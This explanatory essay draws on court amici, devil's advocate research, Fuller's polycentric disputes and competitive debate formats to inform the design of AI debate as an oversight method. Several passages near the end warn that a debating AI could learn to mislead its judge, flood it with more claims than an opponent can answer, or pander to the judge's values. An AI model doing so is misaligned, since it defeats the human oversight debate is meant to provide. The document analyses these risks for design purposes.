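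Winning doesn't prove an argument was sound. In 1989, John Roberts, now the chief justice, argued by court appointment for a man facing a civil penalty 220 times the $585 he had cost the government. Roberts persuaded every justice that the ban on punishing someone twice for the same offence could cover civil fines. The Court disavowed the decision less than ten years later.

### A tested ruling or an invented dispute

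The main argument for the practice is that the Court should hear both sides before it makes a rule for the whole country. Morrison thinks an appointment has small drawbacks and a significant benefit. If the justices accepted every concession, the government's lawyers could undo a ruling or weaken a law by declining to defend it, and a later administration might reverse the government's position again.

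A concession can also hurt people who have no part in the case. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the tax authorities had denied the university a tax exemption because of its segregationist policies. The Reagan administration then sided with the university, which left nobody to speak for students at schools with similar policies. The Court appointed the civil rights lawyer William Coleman to defend the denial, and he won.

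Refusing to decide a case can be unfair to the party the government now supports. Edith Windsor wanted a refund of about $365,000 in estate tax, which she had paid because federal law did not recognise her marriage to a woman. The government agreed that the law was unconstitutional but would not pay until the Supreme Court ruled. If the justices had dismissed the case because the parties agreed, Windsor would have been worse off than if the government had opposed her.

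Goldman objects that the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only real "cases" and "controversies". When the parties no longer disagree, an appointed advocate lets the justices answer a question that the parties chose not to raise. The justices then appear to set their own agenda, which weakens the reputation for neutrality that their authority depends on. Goldman accepts appointments on matters that courts must consider whatever the parties want, such as jurisdiction. By his criteria, 28 of the 43 appointments were justified and 15 were probably unwise.

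Morrison, who supports most appointments, has a similar complaint about *Seila Law*, arguing that any president who wanted to test the removal rule could have fired the director and produced a case with two willing opponents. In *Academic round-up*, law professor Amanda Frost suggests that the disagreement stems from different views of what courts are for. She writes that appointments are easier to justify if courts exist mainly to declare what the law means, and look like overreach if they exist to settle disputes between parties.

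An employer who uses AI debate faces no constitutional limit of this kind, but could still create a dispute where none existed. Suppose two AI systems both recommend interviewing Eve, the applicant who spent three years caring for a parent. Ordering one of them to argue against her might expose a mistake they share. It might also make an easy decision look difficult, as the partisan law students made it look when the facts favoured one side three to one.

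### Missing opponents in secret proceedings

Sometimes the dispute is real but one side cannot take part. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers government surveillance requests in secret, because targets who knew about a request could evade the surveillance. The targets would often object if they could. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 therefore required the court to appoint an amicus when a request raised a novel or significant legal question, unless the court found an appointment inappropriate.

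These amici have more freedom than the Supreme Court's appointees, who must support a particular ruling or position. Under the 2015 law, they were to provide arguments that protect privacy and civil liberties, technical information, or help with other relevant issues. An amicus could therefore conclude that the government was right. In 2018, amici criticised the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted communications for information about Americans. The court accepted some of their criticisms, and the government revised the procedures.

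Under this arrangement, a judge decides whether a question is novel or significant before hearing from any opponent, so if the judge misses a problem, there may be nobody to point it out. AI debate avoids this by providing an opponent every time, but it will then produce arguments against many answers that don't deserve a challenge.

### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Cassell had opposed *Miranda* long before the Court asked him to, but an appointed lawyer doesn't have to believe the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether sincerity matters by comparing real dissenters with devil's advocates, people who argue against a group's view because someone asked them to.

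Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and learned that two other people shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups, another member also agreed. In others, that member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments, which the experimenters had written in advance. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

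The devil's advocate seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held, instead of considering alternatives. People who heard a sincere dissenter make the same arguments had different thoughts. The question they were considering was also one of value, much like those that mock juries answered when they set punitive damages.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether participants had discounted the devil's advocate because they did not know what that person believed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose views were unknown. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate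 who was known to believe the assigned position.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but that nobody can truly argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate keeps objecting however good the reply is, so the others may treat the objections as a formality.

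Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey later studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Including members who initially preferred different options prevented this more effectively than appointing a devil's advocate. The result agrees with Nemeth's, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sincerity as well as her first experiment, because members with different preferences may also have had different arguments.

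Assigned dissent may work better in some forms than others. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticises a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for two opposing plans, as in an AI debate. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to produce their plans. With so few groups, this is only weak evidence against the two-sided format.

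None of these measures shows whether people reached better decisions, since someone can think of many alternatives and still choose a bad one. The setting also differs from AI debate, where the judge listens to two advocates without taking part and may have no initial opinion. If both advocates are playing assigned roles, the judge has reason to discount both.

But many debate judges will start out favouring one side, and the effect of their wariness will then depend on which advocate it applies to. In the tavern-fight experiment, judges who expected guilt may have resisted that expectation because they were wary of the person labelled "prosecution", who argued for the side they already favoured. Nemeth's participants had reason to be wary of the only person who disagreed with them, which would have protected their first opinion. A judge inclined to reject Eve might likewise dismiss the case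 for her because the system was required to make it.

One remedy is to let the systems choose their own answers, as the original debate game does, and hold a debate only when they differ. The systems would then be more like the groups whose members really disagreed. But if both systems made the same mistake, neither would oppose it, so the designers would still need something like an appointed amicus for important questions. The distinction between assigned and sincere advocates is also not sharp, because advocates can come to believe the side they were given.

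Researchers could adapt Nemeth's first experiment to test how much it matters to debate judges whether they are told that the sides were assigned. They could collect debates in which each system was assigned the answer it had already given, and show the same transcripts to two groups of judges. They would tell one group that the systems had chosen their answers, and tell the other only that the researchers had assigned the sides. If judges in the second group stayed closer to their first opinions, the arguments could not be the reason, because both groups would have read the same ones.

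## Disputes with many interdependent parts

An appointed advocate can supply a missing side, but some disputes have too many possible answers for two sides to cover. When a council divides its budget among a dozen services, for example, each sum it grants changes what it can sensibly spend on the rest. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) called such disputes polycentric, an idea he took from Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty*. Settling one part of a polycentric dispute changes the right answer to the others.

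Fuller thought courts handle these disputes badly. He circulated his argument among academics long before it appeared in print, and *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994) credits it with influence in England and North America. If he was right, AI debate may struggle with the same disputes, because it also relies on opposing sides arguing before a judge.

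### An issue to argue about

Fuller's argument has four steps:

1. What sets adjudication apart is how the people affected take part. They have a guaranteed chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments to whoever decides.
2. That chance is worth something only if there is a definite issue for the arguments to address.
3. A polycentric dispute has no such issue, because the right answer to each part depends on the answers to the others.
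4. The parties' arguments therefore lose their point, and adjudication works badly.

The first step distinguishes courts from other ways of deciding by the judge's duty to hear the parties' arguments. Someone judging cattle at a fair may be perfectly impartial but has no duty to hear the farmers. Political campaigners can argue at length, but voters, unlike trial judges, break no rule if they sleep through the arguments.

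Fuller thought that because the parties in court can only argue, the decision must be one that reasons can support. A farmer with too many potatoes can swap some for onions because both traders like the deal, but a judge who ordered the swap would have to defend it on general grounds. A person who says "Give me that!" may be begging or threatening, but a person who claims a right to the thing is appealing to a principle that a judge can test.

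For the third step, Fuller used the will of a New Yorker named Timken, who left a collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which painting. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Neither museum's lawyer could usefully argue about the Renoir without knowing where the other paintings were going. Fuller expected a judge to be tempted to mediate, or to have one museum divide the collection in two and let the other choose a half.

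This dispute had only two parties and no contested facts. Theil (2015) points out in *Polycentricity* that Fuller thought polycentric disputes were difficult because of how their parts are connected, not because their facts are hard to establish.

A second problem in larger disputes is that a decision on one part affects many others. Suppose courts had to set every wage and price in a socialist economy. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the demand for many kinds of steel and plastic, and each of those changes would have effects of its own. The court could not hear everyone affected, and could not even list them in advance, because a rise of three cents a pound might affect different people from a rise of four. Fuller compared this to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand spreads tension through all the others. Pulling twice as hard does not simply double each tension, because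 a weak strand may snap.

According to Theil, Fuller expected that when judges try to settle such disputes anyway, their rulings would have unintended effects, and the judges would bring in people from outside the case, make assumptions about the facts, and recast the problem as one that courts are used to settling. A town that held a separate yes-or-no debate on each item in its budget would be recasting its problem in the same way.

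### Three projects and one budget

Suppose a town has $100 million and is considering a clinic, a swimming pool and a bus line, which would cost $40 million each. Suppose also that everyone agrees what each combination of projects is worth to residents, and that the town can return unspent money to taxpayers.

| Projects funded | Cost ($ million) | Worth ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 40 | 70 |
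| Pool | 40 | 60 |
| Bus line | 40 | 50 |
| Clinic and pool | 80 | 130 |
| Clinic and bus line | 80 | 150 |
| Pool and bus line | 80 | 120 |
| All three | 120 | 220 |

The town holds three debates, each comparing one project with doing nothing. Every project is worth more than it costs, so each should win its debate. Each verdict is a correct answer to the judge's question, but together the verdicts commit the town to spending $120 million.

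The town might then fund the winners in the order it debated them until the money runs out. It would fund the pool and the clinic if it debated those first, but the pool and the bus line if it debated those first. The order of the debates should not matter, so this procedure fails the test of resistance to irrelevant influences.

Ranking the projects by their separate worth removes the effect of order but still gives the wrong answer. It selects the clinic and the pool, which are worth $130 million together, when the clinic and the bus line are worth $150 million. The bus line looks weakest on its own because much of its value lies in bringing patients to the clinic and, to a lesser extent, swimmers to the pool. Once the town has funded the other two, the bus line would add $90 million in value, more than either of them is worth alone, but the town can't afford it with the $20 million it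 has left.

Real disputes are harder because people also disagree about the figures in the last column. Two residents could accept every forecast of patients, swimmers and passengers but still disagree about how much a swim is worth compared with a shorter wait for a doctor.

Mbazira's *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* describes a problem of this kind in *Soobramoney*, a case before South Africa's Constitutional Court. A man with incurable kidney failure asked a public hospital for dialysis, relying on his constitutional rights to life and to emergency treatment. Treating one patient like him cost about 60,000 rand a year. In a debate about him alone, it would be hard to argue that 60,000 rand mattered more than his life. But the Court reasoned that everyone in his position would have the same claim, and that treating them all would take a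 large share of the health budget. It let the hospital keep its dialysis machines for patients who could recover.

The other patients were not parties to the case, but the hospital had reason to raise their needs because it had to treat them from the same budget. A two-sided contest can therefore bring in the wider trade-off if one side is responsible for the whole budget. But the Court accepted the hospital's policy for dividing the money and did not work out the best use of it.

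### Courts that manage schools and hospitals

American judges were already taking on polycentric problems when Fuller's essay was circulating in manuscript. Chayes (1976) argues in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* that the traditional picture of a lawsuit, in which two parties dispute a past event and the winner takes all, no longer described much of what federal courts did. Judges were redesigning institutions in cases about prisons, mental hospitals and segregated schools.

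Such a case can begin with a question that suits two sides, like whether a hospital has denied its patients treatment they have a right to. The remedy is different because, as Chayes notes, a judge can't just order the superintendent to "cease to deny" treatment. Someone has to make several decisions about what the hospital will do instead, and those decisions affect one another.

Chayes describes how judges managed such disputes. They told the parties to negotiate a plan, appointed experts to draft or assess one, and kept the case open to revise the plan later. In Louisville, a judge wrote a school desegregation order in a working conference with school officials and the plaintiffs' lawyer, without formal hearings.

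These methods help to answer the charge that courts can't deal with polycentric disputes, but they also support Fuller's main point, because the judges coped by moving away from two-sided argument towards negotiation and management. Fuller thought that only direction by a manager and agreement between the parties suit strongly polycentric problems. Chayes wrote that, from the traditional perspective, the new kind of case was "recognizable as a lawsuit only because it takes place in a courtroom", though he added that this description was too sensational.

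Dividing a dispute into two sides could also hide disagreement within one of them. In Norwalk, Connecticut, a lawsuit over school integration treated Black and Puerto Rican parents as a single group, but the parents disagreed about a plan that bused only minority pupils. A judge who heard one lawyer for the whole group might never have learned of the disagreement.

Chayes thought courts had some advantages over other institutions, because opposing parties have strong incentives to produce information and judges must respond to complaints that a legislature could ignore. But he called his evidence impressionistic and reported uneven results. Court-ordered changes to electoral districts had worked reasonably well, the results of school desegregation were "at best mixed", and some attempts by courts to run state institutions looked likely to fail. He also listed the counter-argument that a court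 has "little basis for evaluating competing claims on the public purse". The town has the same problem with its three projects.

The legal scholar Owen Fiss defended these cases in 1979 by arguing that courts exist mainly to give meaning to constitutional values, and only secondarily to settle private quarrels. If he is right, a court should not refuse a case about prison conditions merely because the remedy is complicated. This gives courts a reason to take responsibility for such problems, but it doesn't show that argument between two sides is a good way to design the remedy.

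### A matter of degree

Later critics object that nearly every dispute is polycentric to some extent. Mbazira gives the example of a lawsuit about one lawyer's right to privacy, which could set a rule for thousands of other lawyers and their clients. Theil adds that legislatures, managers and markets also produce unintended effects and overlook people who have no say, so interdependence is no special reason to keep a problem out of court. But Mukherjee (2023), in *Complex Remedies in Social Rights Litigation*, still describes social and economic rights claims as polycentric and notes continuing doubts about whether courts are the right bodies to decide them.

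Theil's strongest example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. The decision affected many more people than the children named in the case, but Theil considers it morally sound, and many Black citizens could not vote for the legislatures that might have ended segregation. The example shows why courts should be compared with real alternatives rather than ideal ones. It weakens Fuller's argument less, because the Court could decide on principle whether the law may separate children by race. The more interdependent questions, such as which pupils should attend which schools, arose in the later desegregation cases, whose results Chayes called mixed.

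Fuller wrote that almost all cases have polycentric elements, and that what matters is when they become so significant that adjudication no longer works. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent because it did not build an underpass at the crossing where someone was hurt. If the other crossings on the line are similar, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses at all of them, even though the court heard evidence about only one. Blasting and other construction accidents could then kill more people than the underpasses would save.

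AI debate has the same problem, because training turns verdicts into something like precedents. If judges in a thousand separate debates each favour an expensive treatment for a different sympathetic patient, the system will learn to recommend it for similar patients, though no judge considered the total cost. Fuller thought courts could cope with some interdependence they had not seen at first by revising their precedents when later cases exposed problems. Developers could likewise hold debates about the general policy a set of verdicts implies, and retrain the system if that policy turned out to be bad.

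### Debating parts and debating packages

In the choice between Alaska and Bali, a late passport could settle the debate on its own. Narrowing a debate to a single point like this works well for questions that decompose, meaning that their answers follow from smaller answers that a judge can check one at a time. A mathematical proof fails if any necessary step fails, so two debaters need to argue only about the step they dispute.

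One such point rarely decides a choice between several goods. A debater might prove that the pool will attract a tenth fewer swimmers than the town expects. The judge can check that claim, but fewer swimmers would make the pool only somewhat less valuable, and the judge would still have to decide whether the town should build the bus line instead.

The town could avoid some of these difficulties by asking how to spend the whole $100 million and letting each system propose a complete package. If one system proposed the clinic and the pool, the other could propose the clinic and the bus line and should win. A town that could afford ten projects out of twenty would have 184,756 possible packages, but the debaters would search through them and the judge would compare only two. This matches the theoretical case for debate, in which a good answer is one that no opponent can defeat.

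The opponent needs to see the first package before answering. If both systems had to commit to their answers simultaneously, each might propose a mediocre package, and the judge could only pick the better of the two.

Debating packages also makes the judge's task harder. If both packages include the clinic, the judge can concentrate on whether the bus line or the pool adds more to it. But the judge must weigh many goods at once when the packages have nothing in common, and there may be no single fact that decides between them. The verdict also gives less information for training, because it doesn't show which parts of the winning package deserved to win.

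A judge's choices between packages may be inconsistent. The judge might prefer the clinic and bus line to the clinic and pool because poorer residents need transport, prefer the clinic and pool to the pool and bus line because health matters more than travel, and prefer the pool and bus line to the clinic and bus line because local children have nowhere to swim. Each reason is sensible, but every package loses to another. The system that answers second can therefore always win by picking the package that beats the first system's, so its win isn't evidence that its package is best.

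Changing one item at a time and holding the rest of the package fixed makes the comparisons easier, but it can miss improvements that require two changes together. If nobody can reach the clinic without the bus line, and few people would ride the bus line without the clinic, each might lose to the pool on its own even though the two together would be better than anything else. The order of the changes could also affect the result. Human assemblies face the same risk when they vote on linked options in stages, as Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion did.

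The town could also use debate for only part of the decision. AI systems could argue about how many patients the clinic would treat and how many of them would arrive by bus, and the council could then choose a package after considering the whole budget. This is close to Fuller's direction by a manager. The debates would cover only questions a judge can check, but the council would still have to decide how much a swim is worth compared with a shorter wait for a doctor.

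## Lincoln-Douglas debate and its value and criterion

Lincoln-Douglas debate is a contest in which American high school students argue directly about how much one good is worth compared with another. Each debater proposes a standard for answering the question, and the judge should settle on a standard before deciding which side meets it. Students have used this method since 1979, and the judge of an AI debate about values could work the same way.

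### One resolution, two debaters and a ballot

One student, the affirmative, defends a statement called the resolution, and another, the negative, opposes it. The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) sets the rules. NSDA's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) requires that the resolution call for a value judgment and that every contestant debate both sides during a tournament. The resolution changes every two months. NSDA's *Topics* lists "Outer space colonization is a moral imperative" for September and October 2026, and an earlier resolution was that American juries ought to use nullification when they perceive an injustice.

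The speeches follow a fixed order, and NSDA's *An Introduction to Lincoln-Douglas Debate (LD)* (2014) explains what each is for.

| Speech | Minutes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative case | 6 | Argue for the resolution |
| Negative's questions | 3 | Question the affirmative |
| Negative case | 7 | Argue against the resolution and answer the affirmative |
| Affirmative's questions | 3 | Question the negative |
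| First affirmative reply | 4 | Answer the negative and defend the affirmative case |
| Negative reply | 6 | Answer again and give reasons to vote negative |
| Second affirmative reply | 3 | Answer those reasons and sum up |

Each side speaks for 13 minutes, not counting questions. The affirmative speaks last, but the judge must ignore new arguments in the replies, so neither side can win with a point the other had no chance to answer.

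The judge then fills in a ballot, naming a winner and giving reasons. *Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, a textbook for beginners (Halvorson and Koshy, 2013), calls this a forced choice, because the judge can't pick both sides or neither. Halvorson and Koshy say neither debater has to prove a case completely, because no question of values is entirely true or false. The winner is whoever does more to show that their side is valid as a general principle.

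### First the standard, then the winner

Most debaters build their case on a value and a criterion. The NSDA's *Start Here*, a set of lessons for teachers, defines the value as the highest good in the round, such as justice or freedom. The criterion is the standard for telling which side serves that good. In one example from the lessons, the value is morality and the criterion is treating people with dignity.

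The lesson describes a criterion as a "gateway or measuring stick", but the two can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a policy humiliates a few people and spares many others from humiliation. The policy fails if dignity is a gateway, because nothing that treats anyone without dignity can be moral, but it might score well overall if dignity is a measuring stick.

The criterion also determines which arguments count. In a debate about whether the public's right to know matters more than privacy, the benefits of an informed public count for much more if the criterion is promoting social welfare than if it is protecting individual rights.

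Halvorson and Koshy explain the idea with a basketball coach who must choose between a team of tall, slow players and a team of short, fast ones. The value is reaching the national semi-finals, and the criterion is outscoring opponents. The coach can then compare the short team's long-range shots with the tall team's blocked shots, because both affect the score. The analogy makes the method look easier than it is, because basketball has rules for how many points each shot is worth, and debaters have no such rules for how much freedom to give up for a fairer society.

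### A debate about compulsory voting

NSDA has twice used the resolution "In a democracy, voting ought to be compulsory", in 2013 and 2020. Meyer (2020), in *September October 2020 Lincoln-Douglas Advanced Brief*, sets out arguments that students could use on each side. A simple round based on them might look like this:

| | Affirmative | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Democratic legitimacy | Autonomy |
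| Criterion | Making government represent all citizens | Protecting people from coercion |
| Contention | When voting is optional, politicians cater to the groups that vote most and neglect the rest. | The freedom to vote includes the freedom not to, so the law should not force anyone to express a political opinion. |

If the negative accepts the affirmative's criterion, the judge no longer has to compare representation with freedom, and only has to decide whether compulsory voting makes government more representative. The affirmative can point out that turnout often exceeds 90% in countries with such laws. The negative might reply that people who vote only to avoid a fine will choose carelessly, so their ballots give politicians little information about what they want. This dispute is mostly factual, so evidence could help settle it.

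If each debater insists on their own criterion, the judge has to choose between the two criteria. NSDA's *Role of Value and Criterion* suggests several grounds for preferring one value, such as that it fits the wording of the resolution more closely or that it includes the other value. The affirmative could stress the words "in a democracy". The negative could reply, as Meyer suggests, that political action is legitimate only if people act freely, so legitimacy depends on autonomy.

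The debaters could also agree to be held to both standards. But if the judge thinks compulsory voting would both improve representation and restrict freedom, the two standards support opposite sides. The judge must then decide how much freedom the improvement is worth, which is what the debaters originally disagreed about.

A debater can also win the argument over the standard and still lose the round. Suppose the judge accepts representation rather than autonomy as the standard, but the negative shows that careless ballots would leave government no more representative than before. The negative then wins, even though it argued for autonomy.

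The affirmative could likewise win under the negative's criterion by arguing that compulsory voting coerces people very little. Most existing laws only require citizens to turn up at the polling station, where they can decline to vote. But Meyer notes that the negative can deny that such laws count as compulsory voting. The round might then depend on a definition, and the judge would not have to compare the two values.

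### Recited values and vague criteria

Debaters often use values and criteria badly. Baldwin, in *An Introduction to the Value Premise*, complains that they announce a value at the start and then connect only one of their two or three contentions to it. A debater might choose liberty as the value in a round about the duties of business, then argue that freeing companies from social responsibilities would raise national income, which may be true but isn't an argument about liberty.

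Baldwin, a former champion debater, also objects to criteria that are as vague as the values they are meant to clarify, such as "rights" for "justice" or "growth" for "progress". Almost any policy produces growth of some kind, so growth can't help a judge reject one.

Other contributors to the debate magazine *Rostrum* made similar complaints, describing values as checklist items that students read out and then forgot. Most judges surveyed at the 1999 national tournament considered a value mandatory, but in 2000, more than twenty years after the format began, coaches still had not agreed on how to use one.

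Baldwin's remedy is to choose a standard that either side could win under, define it narrowly enough that some arguments would fail it, and tie every contention to it. Contributors to *Rostrum* also wanted more specific standards. One suggestion was to replace "justice" with "due process", measured by whether officials apply legitimate laws consistently. Another was that, when a resolution sets the public's right to know against the privacy of political candidates, debaters should argue only about whether voters need the private information to decide how to vote.

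Narrow criteria make a judge's task easier, partly by excluding things that matter. For example, someone could think a candidate's medical records are relevant to voters and still think it wrong to publish them. If relevance to voters is the only criterion, the judge can't count that objection. A judge can therefore reach a clear verdict because the criterion excludes the losing side's strongest reason.

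Baldwin wants debaters to keep disputes over values short and thinks the negative should usually accept the affirmative's value if it is fair and relevant. This is sensible in a contest of about 35 minutes. But if two people disagree about compulsory voting because one cares more about representation and the other about freedom, letting the first speaker choose the value gives that speaker a large advantage on the question that divides them.

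### What a verdict means

Debaters don't choose their sides, so it would be unfair to mark one down for defending a view the judge dislikes. NSDA's *Lincoln-Douglas Debate Ballot* tells judges to consider only the arguments the debaters made, and to set aside their own opinions and any arguments they would have made. The *General Debate Judge Guide* goes further and asks judges to treat an unanswered argument as valid even if they disagree with it. Guidance from another league, NCFCA (2025), lets judges apply "a filter of common sense".

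A win for the affirmative therefore means that one debater argued better for compulsory voting than the other argued against it. It doesn't show that voting ought to be compulsory. The same student could argue the other side that afternoon and win, without either judge having made a mistake. The verdict also doesn't simply reward polished speaking, because judges award points for that separately. The ballot even has a box for a "low-point win", in which the winner receives fewer points than the loser.

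Judges may not be able to set their values aside completely. If both debaters argue reasonably for their criteria, a judge will find it hard to choose between representation and freedom without some view of how much each matters. Judges' voting records can show how much their own views affect the result.

AI debate needs a different rule for facts, because its judge is supposed to reward true statements and shouldn't accept a false claim just because the other system missed it. The right rule for values is less obvious. If judges rely on their own values, training will teach the systems to appeal to those values. If judges set their own values aside, the more persuasive system gets to choose the standard, and nothing in the rules ensures that it chooses a good one.

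### How competition changed the contest

Lincoln-Douglas debate began as a reaction to policy debate, in which teams of two argue over detailed government plans. McCordick (2017), a former high school debater, explains that policy judges treated any unanswered argument as conceded, so debaters learned to make more arguments than their opponents had time to answer. Some spoke at over 300 words a minute. In 1979, an executive from Phillips Petroleum, the contest's main sponsor, watched a round at the national championship and couldn't follow it. The organisers responded by creating Lincoln-Douglas debate, which was meant to reward plain persuasion about values.

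According to McCordick, the new format soon changed in the same way. At tournaments that drew students from across the country, debaters spoke faster and used more evidence. Some refused to debate the resolution and made procedural or theoretical arguments instead, such as about whether the opponent was debating fairly. Meyer's brief shows how far debaters could move from questions of principle. It suggests that the negative could argue that compulsory voting would swing the 2020 presidential election to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and that this would be harmful.

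Successful debaters also learned to adapt to each judge. They might speak slowly and avoid jargon for a parent, then race through technical arguments for a former debater. This is good training in communication, but it also means the arguments a judge hears depend partly on what the debaters think that judge will accept.

McCordick concludes that debate now puts "victory over truth". In a comment on the article, Christopher McNally, who judged for eight years, blames judges for giving ridiculous arguments as much weight as serious ones. Another commenter, Rick Brundage, replies that debate was never mainly a search for truth. Brundage thinks debate teaches students to test evidence and to persuade people who see things differently, and that opponents are usually quick to expose far-fetched predictions.

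Others defend the newer styles because they let students raise a wider range of arguments. *in defense of progressive debate* credits competition with producing new arguments with educational value. Tidd, in *A Big Tent for Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, had already complained that accepted theory needlessly restricted which philosophical approaches students could use. Alston and Timmons, in *Nobody Knows the Trouble I See*, criticise the way many students, judges and coaches on the national circuit view arguments about race and gender. If the rules allow only a standard value and a narrow reading of the resolution, a debater may be unable to challenge an assumption that both sides share.

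These accounts are personal testimony, so they don't show how common the changes were or whether verdicts became worse. The defences also concern what students learn, whereas AI debate is useful only if it leads to good verdicts. A student who overwhelms an opponent with weak arguments may still learn something, but an AI system rewarded for doing so would learn to mislead its judge. The original debate game limits the number and length of statements, which should help. But if judges treat unanswered claims as conceded, a system could gain by packing its statements with more claims than its opponent can answer.

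### Values in AI-generated debates

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that people and AI systems appeal to when they debate. The study used 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions, with one human debate on each, and had five AI systems generate debates on the same topics. Four were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fifth was R-Debater, a system built for debating.

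An AI tool picked out the reasons in each speech and scored how strongly each one appealed to ten broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Li and colleagues then measured how widely a speech spread its appeals, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the speech's appeals that goes to each value. *H* is zero if a speech appeals to only one value and rises as the appeals spread more evenly over more values.

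The AI debates drew on about 5.5 values on average, compared with 4.9 in the human debates. The difference was clearer within single speeches, where average entropy was 1.25 for humans and ranged from 1.47 to 1.55 across the AI systems. On the topic "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human debaters kept returning to human dignity and care for others. R-Debater also brought in pleasure, achievement, security and personal freedom.

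Li and colleagues then asked 120 members of university debate teams to rate debates without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges rated GPT-5.4's values as slightly clearer than those of the human debaters (6.01 against 5.77), but less focused (5.47 against 5.91). When comparing a human debate with an AI one, they chose the human debate as more focused 74% of the time.

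The pattern was weaker on topics about values. Over a whole debate on such a topic, the AI systems spread their appeals about as widely as people did, and two of them slightly less widely. People also changed their mix of values more than the AI systems did between their first and last speeches. They may have been responding to their opponents or losing track of their own case, and the measurements don't show which.

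A speech that appeals to six values without ranking them leaves the judge to decide which matters most. Requiring a value and criterion might therefore help AI debaters more than human ones. But Li and colleagues warn that a wide spread of values can also reflect an effort to include several points of view, and a tightly focused speech on compulsory voting might ignore freedom.

The study didn't test Lincoln-Douglas debate, and the systems were never asked to state a value or criterion. Researchers could generate debates on the same resolutions with and without that requirement, then ask judges what standard they used. If judges of the same debate named the same standard more often when the systems had to state one, the requirement would have made the basis of the verdict clearer. To test whether it also narrowed the debate too much, researchers could show the judges the strongest argument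 that the standard excluded and count how many changed their verdict.

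## Verdicts and belief change in tournament debate

Two judges who hear the same debate may pick different winners, just as trial judges and juries disagree in about a quarter of criminal trials. Tournaments make this disagreement easy to study because several judges can watch the same round and record their verdicts before discussing it. Tournaments also assign sides at random, so researchers can measure how arguing for a position affects the debater's own beliefs.

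### Experts and newcomers in the same room

Barnes's *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* studied the 2014 HWS Round Robin, which invites 16 of the best debate teams in the world. It uses the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams support a motion and two oppose it. Judges rank the four teams by how persuasive they were, rather than declaring a winning side, and are supposed to judge as a typical educated, intelligent person would.

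Barnes tested this by recruiting 40 staff, faculty and high-performing students who had never encountered competitive debate. After about 30 minutes of orientation, they watched the tournament's 20 preliminary debates in panels of three, alongside the expert judges. The newcomers were told to accept or reject a claim as an ordinary educated person would, whether or not another debater had refuted it. Every judge wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate, and each panel then settled on a final ranking.

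Barnes measured how far two judges' rankings of four teams differed by counting the pairs of teams they put in a different order. If one judge ranks the teams A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they disagree about A and B and about C and D, so the score is 2. Opposite rankings score 6, because four teams make six pairs. For a panel of three, Barnes added the scores for the three pairs of judges. The maximum is 12, because at most two of those pairs can disagree about the order of any two teams.

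Before discussion, the average number of disagreements per panel, out of 18 comparisons, was 5.9 for experts, 6.5 for newcomers and 8.9 for rankings drawn at random. Two experts therefore disagreed about which of two teams was better roughly 33% of the time, and two newcomers 36% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. No expert panel began in full agreement, and the gap between experts and newcomers was small enough to be due to chance.

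After discussion, the two kinds of panel gave the same ranking, or differed only by swapping two neighbouring teams, in 44% of cases. Random rankings would come that close in 17%. But under the newcomers' rankings, two of the four finalists would still have reached the final, while the other two would have placed eighth and ninth.

Discussion moved the experts further from their first rankings than it moved the newcomers (1.8 versus 1.3 on the six-point scale), although the experts had started slightly closer together. Barnes could not tell whether the experts had noticed something important or talked themselves out of sound first impressions.

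These results are mildly encouraging for AI debate, because people with almost no training ranked the debaters much as experts did. But the two groups agreed about who was persuasive, and a skilled debater can be persuasive while arguing for the wrong side. The sample was small, and the tournament was unusual. Most of the experts probably knew the debaters' reputations, while the newcomers did not. Evenly matched teams may also be harder to rank than ordinary ones.

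### Speaking order and politics

Both kinds of panel tended to favour the closing opposition team, which speaks last, and to mark down the opening government team, which speaks first, though the newcomers did so more strongly. Barnes found the same pattern in seven years of results from the tournament and in the 2014 world championships, and concluded that it comes from how the speaking positions affect an audience rather than from habits experienced judges have learned.

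Speaking order has nothing to do with the merits of a motion, so its effect on verdicts looks like a failure by judges to resist an irrelevant influence. However, the judges may have ranked persuasiveness correctly, since the last team can answer all the others without being answered. Under either explanation, judges in an AI debate would be rewarding a system for its place in the order. Designers could hold each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treat the verdict as unreliable if it changes.

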